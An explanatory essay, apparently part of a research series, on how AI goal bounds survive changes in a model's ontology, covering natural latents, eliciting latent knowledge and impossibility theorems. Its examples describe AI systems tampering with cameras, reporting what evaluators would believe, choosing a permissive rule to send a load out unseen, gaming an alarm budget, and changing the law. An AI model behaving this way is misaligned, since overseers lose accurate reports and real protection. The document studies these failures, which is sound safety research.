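If the engineers had put one position sensor on the cart and another on the load, the agent could have worked out where its outfit was from either reading, as long as the cart and the load travelled together. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that if a concept can be worked out from either reading in this way, and also accounts for everything the two readings have in common, then every other model that explains the same readings contains it. This theorem proves that a map φ exists, whereas the preservation theorems take one as given.

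### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. In an ontological crisis, Alice's would be the old model and Bob's the new one. Both models describe two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with its own hidden variable, or latent. A latent can consist of many variables, so Bob's could be the entire hidden state of his model. The theorem assumes that both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.

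It also assumes that each latent mediates between the observables, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. For example, early rolls of a die with unknown bias help predict later rolls only because they reveal information about the bias. If the bias were already known, the early rolls would not improve the prediction.

A variable is redundant if it can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which any small patch of the bicycle reveals. The colour may still fail to mediate between two patches, since they could also share a shadow.

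A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far apart have almost nothing else in common, because the molecules' chaotic motion destroys other shared information. De Blanc's example of a goal at risk was holding a region at a particular temperature, which by this standard is one of the easier goals to translate.

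### Why the other model must contain the concept

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The proof is short for variables with finitely many values. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability, given that value, that R equals some particular r. Since R, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) each equal r with probability p, and both equal r with probability p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the probability that both equal r is p × p. Therefore p = p², and p is either 0 or 1. Λ thus determines whether R equals r, and since this is true for every r, R is a function of Λ.

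By the translation theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" direction follows from the central theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. The theorem gives a function from the states of Bob's model to those of Alice's, and this function is a refinement map for that one concept.

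For the "only if" direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. He can do this because X₁ trivially mediates, since once we know X₁, we learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. It is therefore redundant, and since we assumed that it mediates, it is natural. We need that assumption because a constant is a function of every latent but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

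A concept that is not natural may still translate into a particular new model, but Alice can't count on that before she knows which model it will be. The theorem also doesn't specify the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real observables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something already known. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the mediator is known. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about the redundant variable that can remain after seeing only one of the observables. Then the uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator, is at most

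ε_med + 2ε_red.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was the majority, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The first batch's majority is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same one. The two majorities differ mainly when the bias is close to one half, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. Treating the two observables separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem is informative here, unlike the approximate preservation theorem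 for an agent that looks far ahead.

### The cart and the load again

Let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of position sensors on the cart and the load. While the cart and load move together, "where the outfit is" is a natural latent. We can learn it from either sensor, and once we know it, knowing one reading doesn't help us predict the other. Bob's model has separate variables x and y for the cart and the load, and the theorem guarantees that the outfit's place is a function of them. That function sends (0,0) to Yard and (1,1) to Street.

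But the theorem determines the function only on states with nonzero probability. As long as the cart and the load never separate, it doesn't determine the function's values at (0,1) and (1,0), so all four maps with the right old labels are still possible.

Redundancy fails once the agent starts to unhitch its load. Suppose the cart is in the yard half the time, and the load is in a different place from the cart in one observation out of ten. The cart's place still mediates, and it can still be read from the cart's sensor, but someone who sees only the load's sensor is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where the cart is. The load's place has the same errors with the sensors swapped, so naturalness gives no reason to prefer either reading of "Street".

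If the cart and the load are apart in only one of 1,000 observations, the uncertainty falls to 0.011 bits, and the outfit's place again looks like a good approximate natural latent. But that figure is an average, and like the error rate of a learned map, it would rise if the agent began to send its load away often.

Adding sensors doesn't remove the ambiguity. If two sensors track the cart, the cart's position is a natural latent over their readings, however often the load leaves the cart. If two more track the load, the load's position is also a natural latent over their readings. Any new model that explains all four readings then contains both concepts, and the agent must still decide which one its bound was about.

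### What the two agents must agree on

The theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but agents usually adopt a new model because it predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the models have to agree only about the chosen X₁ and X₂.

The diamond-making AI shows that this reply is substantial. Its atomic and nuclear models make different predictions about radioactive decay, but they could still make the same predictions about how two chips of the same stone scratch glass and bend light. If "diamond" is a natural latent over such tests, the nuclear model contains it. The theorem even settles the case of carbon-14, because a chip made of carbon-14 passes the same tests and therefore counts as diamond. The two observables still agree in this new case, whereas the cart's sensor and the load's sensor give conflicting readings as soon as the load leaves. However, the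 result for carbon-14 depends on the choice of tests. If the tests had included a Geiger counter, the two models would have made different predictions about the observables, and the theorem would not have applied.

Near agreement is not enough in general. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) had already given a counterexample. Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a channel. On one hypothesis, the output always copies the input, so the input is a natural latent of a million bits. On the other, the output is unrelated to the input, so there is nothing to explain and the natural latent is empty. Alice gives the second hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, and the copying hypothesis the rest. Bob does the reverse. Each agent's latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between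 their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits.

One commenter doubts that this is a defect, because a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts a great deal. For example, a short paper describing a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. The commenter also suggests that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latent, and weigh them against each other. This is a persuasive account of how agents should learn, but it is less reassuring for an agent with a goal bound, because the bound is supposed to hold even after this sort of discovery.

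Wentworth and Lorell later found a partial repair. They build a latent by redrawing each observable from its distribution given all the others, and they can bound how much this latent changes between two similar distributions. They call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) shows that if a latent over a mixture of regimes remains natural when the regimes' weights change, it is natural in every regime. An agent could use this result to test for fragile concepts, but only against regimes it has thought to include. If it includes one in which the load wanders independently and increases that regime's weight, "where the outfit is" stops being natural.

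The agents must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. The division affects both which concepts are natural, as it did with the pairs of sensors, and how large the error is. Wentworth and Lorell advise against treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. Two batches of 500 rolls are likely to give a much better bound.

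### How often natural latents exist

For two observables, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that common value is known. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates this to three older measures from information theory:

- Gács–Körner common information is the size of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from either observable alone.
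- Mutual information is the number of bits that each observable reveals about the other.
- Wyner common information is the size of the smallest mediator.

The three measures always come in this order, from smallest to largest, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. Even a little noise can make them unequal. If two sensors always show the same random bit, each measure is 1 bit. If a random bit replaces one sensor's reading 1% of the time, mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but Gács–Körner information drops to 0.

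If the cart and the load are apart in one observation out of ten, their positions have the same probabilities as one of the post's examples, a bit that flips 10% of the time. The three measures are then 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. The smallest mediator is the position of an invented "outfit" rather than that of the cart or the load. Each sensor independently misreports the outfit's position about 5% of the time.

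*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how small the errors can be. It measures redundancy error as a remainder, the information about the latent that one observable adds once the other is known. For any latent Λ, the two remainders add up to

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ),

where I stands for mutual information and the last term is the mediation error. With an exact mediator that term is zero, so the total is smallest for the smallest mediator. For the cart and the load, it is 0.873 − 0.531, or about 0.34 bits, and no choice of concept can reduce it without leaving some of the connection between them unexplained.

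For two Gaussian (bell-curve) observables with correlation ρ, the remainder per observable under exact mediation is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ). This bound approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, then drops to zero when the two observables are identical. Allowing some mediation error helps, but for strongly correlated observables the larger of the two errors can't go below about a fifth of a bit. The *Introduction* to this series of posts grants that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian. But the half-bit also appears in Wentworth and Lorell's die example, where a second run of rolls, as long as the first, halves the variance of the estimated bias. This adds half a bit of information however long the runs are.

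That is often harmless. Half a bit corresponds to narrowing the typical error by about 30%, and after a million rolls the error is already tiny. The difference could matter for a stopping level that depends on the last decimal place, but not for one with a reasonable margin. Concepts such as the outfit's place are a larger difficulty, because there the missing fraction of a bit is what distinguishes Yard from Street.

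### Whether a bound uses such concepts

Even where natural latents exist, nothing ensures that a goal bound refers to one. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that agents have a vast number of latents and that naturalness does not pick out the ones that matter. A budget, for example, depends on a running total of past costs. If only one counter records that total, no second observable determines it, so the total is not redundant, even if it is important to the designers.

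Some bounds translate better than this suggests. "Neither the cart nor the load may be in the street" combines two concepts, each natural over its own pair of sensors. A new model that explains those sensors' readings therefore also determines whether the agent has violated the bound. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to outlast the current theory should work with natural latents over the relevant parts of the world. Designers could try the same with bounds if they know in advance which distinctions will matter.

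### Other theories of shared concepts

The closest rival is condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks and tag each one with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, aiming to fetch as little text as possible whatever the visitor asks. Material that helps with two questions should therefore go in its own notebook with both tags, so that a visitor who asks both doesn't receive it twice. In the theory, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latents. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerks fetch no more information than the answers contain.

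*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains what two agents with perfect condensations of the same given variables must share. Any latent in one condensation, together with every latent whose tags include all of its tags, determines and is determined by the corresponding combination in the other condensation. Perfection requires, among other things, that each given variable alone determines every latent that contributes to it. When the condensations are only approximate, some of a concept's information may be in neighbouring latents, so the agent may need a larger combination to recover it. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case.

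Condensation has the advantage of handling many overlapping concepts at once. Suppose the given variables are two sensor readings from the cart and two from the load. If the cart and the load always move together, a single notebook with all four tags is perfect. If they move independently, one notebook for the cart and one for the load is perfect. If they are apart 10% of the time, neither arrangement is perfect. With separate notebooks, a visitor who asks about both receives 0.53 bits too many. If the clerks put the cart's place in a shared notebook and record only the load's departures from it in another, a visitor who asks about the load alone receives 0.47 bits too many. When the cart and the load go from always moving together to moving independently, the theory gives clear concepts before and after the change, but they are different concepts.

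Condensation also needs a shared starting point. *Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories assume the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive the shared abstract concepts from those variables. Demski prefers to treat the given variables as questions of interest rather than raw observations. A designer could then include "is anything dangerous in the street?" among them, but the new model would need an interpretation of that question before the theorem could help.

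Machine-learning researchers instead assume that some true set of concepts generated the data and ask when a learner can recover it. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), a learner can do this if the data contain sufficiently diverse classes of observations, and can still identify some concepts by comparing a few classes when the full condition fails. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) contains a theorem that a language model's internal representation is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts, provided that the possible next words are diverse enough and the preceding text almost completely determines the concepts.

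The diversity condition is intuitive, since a child learns to separate "furry" from "animal" by seeing furry things that are not animals and animals that are not furry. An agent whose cart and load have always moved together sees no such contrast until it unhitches the load. The old label "Street" dates from before then.

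## Fixing the map with human feedback

The engineers could unhitch the load, push it into the street and tell the agent whether this state, which it has never seen, counts as "Street". That one label, on the state (0,1), is enough to decide between φ = x and φ = y. For this to work in general, people must be able to label the cases that matter, and training on those labels must produce an agent that applies the intended map to cases nobody labelled.

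### How many labels it takes

With ten features that have always moved together, the engineers would need 511 more labels to single out one of the 2^511 maps that respect the old actions. If the agent assumes the bound follows a single feature, four well-chosen labels are enough, because each can eliminate about half of the remaining features.

That assumption can fail even when every label is correct. Suppose the engineers meant that none of the ten features may be in the street. They show the agent a state with features 1 to 5 in the street, then one with features 1 to 3, then one with features 1 and 2, and finally one with only feature 1. They correctly label all four "Street". The only single-feature map that fits these labels is the one that follows feature 1, so the agent concludes that the other nine features may be in the street.

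The engineers can see where the cart and the load are. But an AI with a better model than ours may reach states that people can't recognize, and they may then label those states wrongly or be unable to label them at all.

### What is true and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates a vault built to protect a diamond. A predictor takes a camera feed and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report such facts.

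The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on scenes that they fully understand and hope that it will also answer correctly when they don't. However, two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. In effect, it applies a refinement map for one concept.
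- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator are both right about the simple scenes, so they have the same training loss. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

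Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then label the result. This defeats a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that imitates a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training a predictor may produce knowledge more efficiently than science does. People could also adopt the best predictive model that a computer can find. In the worst case, that model contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and people using it would face an ontological crisis of their own.

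### The impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams, which are networks in which arrows show what influences what. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are the agent's choices, and a utility variable scores the outcome. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent observes that variable when it decides.

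In the example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so it is latent for them. They can't score an answer about sunshine by comparing it with the truth, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility variable.

A distributional shift changes how some variables behave, as when the reports start coming from a hotter country. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that returns a policy for every shift, and call it robustly capable if that policy is always optimal. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. They prove that truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding truthful answers therefore encourages honesty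 wherever someone can check them.

The difficulty comes from cases that nobody checks. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is optimal for U during training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and some Ũ that differs substantially from U outside training, the strategy may output an agent that pursues Ũ there. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

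The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every shift. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U under the training distributions, so the strategy may output it. But it does very badly by U under some other shift, because the two functions diverge.

To apply the lemma to ELK, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, who rewards the agent for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator. They prove two theorems about it:

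- **Theorem 5.1:** if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.
- **Theorem 5.2:** if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under another distribution, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

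The second theorem follows from Lemma 1. Let U reward the most probable answer and let Ũ reward agreement with the evaluator. The two have the same optimal policies as long as the evaluator is always right, but they reward different answers under the shift that makes the evaluator wrong.

The cart example shows how the theorems work. Suppose the question is whether the load is in the street. The evaluator sees only the cart's position sensor, while the agent sees sensors on both the cart and the load. The table gives the share of answers that the evaluator marks as right.

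| Training cases | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The load is always with the cart | 100% | 100% |
| The load is somewhere else in one case out of ten | 90% | 100% |
| The load is always with the cart, but the evaluator misreads the sensor at random in one case out of ten | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, the agents are tied, and Theorem 5.2 applies if the load may leave the cart later. In the second row, the simulator does better, as expected from Theorem 5.1. In the third row, the agent can't predict the evaluator's mistakes, so its best guess about the verdict is also its best guess about the truth, and both agents give the same answers.

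### What is and is not impossible

Theorem 5.2 applies only to training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, and it shows that such strategies cannot guarantee an honest agent. It does not give the probability of a dishonest result. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may output either one. They omit this condition from their abstract, which states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy could score only behaviour and still reliably produce honest agents if the learning algorithm happened to favour them. Developers could rely on this only if they knew about that tendency and had reason to expect it to persist.

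There is some evidence of such preferences. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of its errors but copied others. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the hardest to remove, because a simple rule can reproduce them.

In their own method, they tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then describe a better evaluator when people use the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. An automated grader rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop caused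 by the slanted training.

In the other experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The evaluator gave a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. If s was uniform over that range, it averaged 1, so a model without information about s had nothing to gain by rejecting wrong answers. A model given s could learn to reject them whenever s was below 1. When the researchers then described an evaluator with s = 0, the rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine training runs failed to improve. This is encouraging, but training had already rewarded honesty in some cases, and no training case used an evaluator as strict as the final one. The theorem therefore allows a different result outside the training range.

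The theorems also don't address the main difficulty of an ontological crisis. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. In the cart example, everyone agrees on what "the load" is. The impossibility result therefore holds even without an ontology mismatch. With a mismatch, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to define one for a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

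### When the agent gains from the wrong map

Lemma 1 applies directly to goal bounds as well as to answering questions. Let U penalize states that count as Street under φ = y, and let Ũ penalize those that count as Street under φ = x. If the cart and the load are together in every training case, U and Ũ have the same optimal policies. Training that doesn't distinguish between them may produce an agent that follows either map. If the engineers meant to protect the street from the load, φ = x is too permissive, because it allows the load into the street as long as the cart stays out.

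If the new states do occur in training, the agent's other objectives can break the tie in favor of the wrong map. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for each delivery it makes by sending the load out alone, and the evaluator deducts 100 points each time it notices a violation. An agent that follows φ = y keeps the load in the yard and earns nothing. An agent that follows φ = x earns 10 points per trip if the evaluator watches only the cart, and still averages 5 points per trip if the evaluator notices the load on 5% of trips. The evaluator must notice more than one violation in ten before the cautious policy scores higher.

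A similar preference could arise after training if the agent must choose among candidate maps itself. If it picks the map that allows the highest reward, it will choose φ = x whenever sending the load out is profitable. An agent with no use for the new action would have no such motive. Whether a real agent would choose this way depends on its design, but the labels from before the crisis don't count against the permissive map.

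### What a cautious identifier would have to do

A forum post, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, takes the opposite approach. It assumes that an algorithm can extend human concepts from a limited set of easy cases, and examines what would follow. The algorithm must be conservative, meaning that it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It must also be helpful, meaning that it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The algorithm may rely on the predictor already computing something close to what the algorithm needs.

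If such an algorithm always exists, people can run it repeatedly. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so they can add it to the labelled cases and run the algorithm again. If this process never gets stuck, it eventually answers every case correctly, including cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them. The post calls this implausible because such revisions depend on what people value, and the original labels contained only answers to factual questions. It reports an unsuccessful search for a proof that no such algorithm exists.

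Commenters first objected to the repetition. One imagined a classifier for essays of up to 100,000 characters that learns to ignore one more trailing space in each round, so it improves forever without learning anything about longer essays. The writers agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases.

Others argued that repetition can't create information, because anything the algorithm correctly infers in a later round must already follow from the original labels. The writers agreed, but replied that the question is how much information those labels contain, since the rounds might be steps in one long calculation. Each round must also be very reliable. If each had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 rounds were all right would be only about 37%. The writers suggested combining predictors that use different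 sensors, but a commenter pointed out that predictors can share the same errors however many are combined.

The most direct objection is that two situations can have the same labelled cases but different correct answers to a new case, so a safe algorithm must answer "no" in both. The reply was that this reasoning would also make ordinary machine learning impossible, although classifiers do learn to tell cats from dogs. That is a good defence of learning that usually works, but it doesn't support a guarantee that the algorithm never wrongly answers "yes".

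The cart example contains two such situations. Suppose the question is "Is this state permitted?" and the easy set contains only (0,0) and (1,1). In one situation the engineers care about the cart, and in the other they care about the load, so each of the other two states is permitted in one situation and forbidden in the other. A conservative algorithm must answer "no" for both states, however much computation it uses, so it can't be helpful.

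Another commenter replied that the algorithm could answer the easy cases and some hard but unambiguous ones, and call the rest ambiguous. A planner could then look for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe, without deciding whether a diamond taken apart and reassembled is still the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues similarly restrict their problem to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. A hacked camera is an unambiguous case because people would know what to call it if they could see what had happened.

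The writers answered with an example in which a surgical plan would turn a dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. To answer "ambiguous" in the right cases, an algorithm must treat mirroring as important for dogs but not for diamonds, and the writers argue that this requires information about what people value in each.

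The proposal to leave cases unresolved is still the strongest reply for a goal bound. An agent can avoid (0,1) and (1,0) without knowing which one its designers meant to forbid, as long as it recognizes that its candidate maps disagree there. This can fail, as in the dog example, where an agent that considers only maps based on healthy-looking organs would find no disagreement and so nothing to avoid.

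### Evidence from inside the model

Christiano and colleagues conclude that information beyond behaviour seems necessary, since many reporters behave identically in training. They consider rewarding properties that the direct translator should have, and look for a counterexample to each:

| Preference in training | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reporters | A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
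| Fast reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's calculations | Human reasoning may be cheap to simulate on the training cases |
| Reporters that read early stages of the predictor | The theft comes before the final video | The predictor may establish early that people will be fooled |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, but the videos are identical. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator's answers can differ. For the cart, this test would reject a reporter that ignores both positions. It would not distinguish φ = x from φ = y, since each responds to a real difference in the world.

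Some experiments suggest that models contain information that their answers don't reflect. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarizes work by Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Linear probes of the middle layers could often recover knowledge that was independent of the model's final answer.

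*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, "honest" persona inside a model to report what the main persona hides. The honest persona reached 96% detection accuracy on an Anthropic benchmark, which uses a model that had learned to exploit fictional flaws in its reward system. Outside observers couldn't see these flaws, so surface clues alone can't explain the result, although the persona relies partly on shortcuts, according to the paper. When the researchers asked the persona to describe itself without any preceding conversation, it often listed the specific exploits, which it had never been trained to do.

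Other methods change the model's activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) adds random noise to them or pushes them in a direction associated with honesty, to disrupt refusals and false answers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) extracts directions linked to hidden behaviours and uses them to train a model to report on itself, so that an auditor can ask it questions in plain English.

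In the experiments on systematic errors and fictional flaws, the researchers knew the hidden fact and could check whether a method had found it. In an ontological crisis, there is no known answer to check against. *Two challenges for ELK* adds that it may be difficult to distinguish a model's beliefs from its other representations. A network that predicts people well will also represent what they would believe, and a probe trained on cases where people are right could find either that representation or the model's own beliefs.

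Even a perfect probe for the cart and the load would not show which of them "Street" referred to, but it could let people label cases they would otherwise misjudge. If the agent honestly reports that the cart is in the yard and the load is in the street, the engineers can decide whether that violates the bound, even if their own camera shows only the cart. This works as long as the agent can describe the new state in terms they understand. For carbon-14, the engineers would have to learn what a neutron is before they could decide whether the difference matters to them.

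## How a goal bound can fail under a correct map, or when no map exists

The bound can fail even if the engineers answer every question the agent asks and the agent ends up with exactly the map φ they intended. The new model may contain steps that the old one ruled out, so a proof about the old model no longer covers the new one. The bound may also translate perfectly but no longer serve its purpose. After some changes of ontology, no suitable map exists.

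### A gap in the fence

In this example, a fence with a locked gate surrounds the cart's yard. In the coarse model the gate is the only way out, so while it stays locked, no step leads from Yard to Street. The engineers prove that the cart never enters Street, whatever the agent does. The agent then divides the yard into 100 squares and discovers that square 37 adjoins a gap in the fence. The cart and its load stay together this time, so φ is not in doubt. It maps every square inside the fence to Yard and everything outside it to Street.

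The fine model has a step from square 37 to the street. Under φ, this is a step from Yard to Street, which the coarse model lacks. The simulation condition therefore fails, and the preservation theorem doesn't apply.

The pulled-back bound, "Never enter a state that φ sends to Street", still has a definite meaning in the new model, and an agent that checks its plans against this rule can detect and avoid the gap. The engineers have lost only their proof that the check was unnecessary. But if they relied on that proof, they may have left the rule out of the goal, and then the agent has no reason to avoid the gap when going through it would shorten the delivery route.

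The agent can find this fault by comparing two models it already has, and it can often repair the proof. Adding the missing step to the coarse model restores the simulation condition, but the coarse model can then leave the Yard, so the proof fails. A better repair is to split the Yard into square 37 and the other 99 squares, as the counterexample method does. With the Street, the new coarse model has three states. If the agent stays out of square 37 and nothing else can move the cart there, the coarse model never leaves the 99 squares and, by the theorem, neither does the fine model.

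The repaired proof covers only the exits in the new model. If a tunnel under the yard is missing from both models, the proof is still valid and the cart can still get out. An agent whose model keeps improving may have to repair the proof again after each discovery.

### A budget that counts the wrong thing

A bound can also fail to serve its purpose while the simulation condition holds. Suppose an AI maintains a building with ten alarms and earns a point for every detector it switches off to save power. At most two alarms may be off at any time. In the AI's coarse model, each alarm is a single device with one switch. The AI then discovers that each alarm contains five detectors and works as long as at least three of them are on. The old switch turned all five on or off together, but the AI can now switch them separately.

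The map φ assigns each alarm the state of the majority of its detectors, which also determines whether the alarm works. Switching off one detector either leaves the alarm on or turns it off, and the coarse model allows both. The theorem therefore applies, and it guarantees that an AI following the translated rule never has more than two alarms off.

The AI switches off two detectors in every alarm. This changes 20 of the 50 detectors but none of the alarms, so the AI hasn't used any of its budget. It can then switch off all five detectors in two of the alarms. With two detectors off in each of the other eight, that makes 10 + 16 = 26 detectors, more than half. Before the discovery, the AI could switch off only ten under the same budget.

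The building is now much less safe. Suppose each working detector has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month. An alarm with all five detectors on stops working only if at least three fail, a chance of about 0.001%. An alarm with two detectors off stops working if any of the other three fails, a chance of about 3%. With two detectors off in every alarm, the chance of losing at least one of the ten alarms that month rises from about 0.01% to 26%.

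The engineers could count detectors instead. Two alarms contain ten detectors, so the new limit would be ten. Or they could add up the fraction of each alarm's detectors that are off and limit the sum to 2. An alarm with two of its five detectors off would then count as 0.4 of a change. These rules are equivalent when every alarm has five detectors, but they differ if one alarm turns out to have 55, as in the last line of the table.

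| Plan | Alarms off (limit 2) | Detectors off (limit 10) | Sum of fractions (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off two five-detector alarms completely | 2, allowed | 10, allowed | 2.0, allowed |
| Switch off two detectors in each of ten alarms | 0, allowed | 20, forbidden | 4.0, forbidden |
| Switch off three detectors in each of three alarms | 3, forbidden | 9, allowed | 1.8, allowed |
| Switch off one alarm with 55 detectors completely | 1, allowed | 55, forbidden | 1.0, allowed |

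Both alternatives stop the AI from switching off two detectors in every alarm, which the original rule allows. But they also let it silence three alarms by switching off nine detectors, which the original rule forbids. A limit of eight detectors would prevent this, but it would also forbid switching off two whole alarms, which the engineers had allowed. The engineers could instead count every alarm that has any detector off, but then the AI couldn't replace one faulty detector in each of three alarms at the same time.

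The right rule depends on why the engineers set the limit. If they wanted at least eight alarms to work tonight, they should count alarms. If each detector needs an expensive recalibration after it has been off, they should count detectors. If losing part of an alarm does proportional harm, they should count fractions of alarms. If they wanted the alarms to survive random faults, none of the three rules fits well, because what matters is how many spare detectors each alarm has. In the old model, one number worked for all these purposes. The new model describes the detectors in detail but doesn't include the reason for the limit.

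The AI's own actions separated quantities that used to change together. *Reward splintering for AI design* discusses a similar case, in which an AI enforces the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons outside the AI's control. A powerful AI might be able to influence the law, and could then improve its enforcement record by changing it. The essay suggests that an AI should be especially cautious when its own policy breaks such a correlation.

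### Temperature without classical atoms

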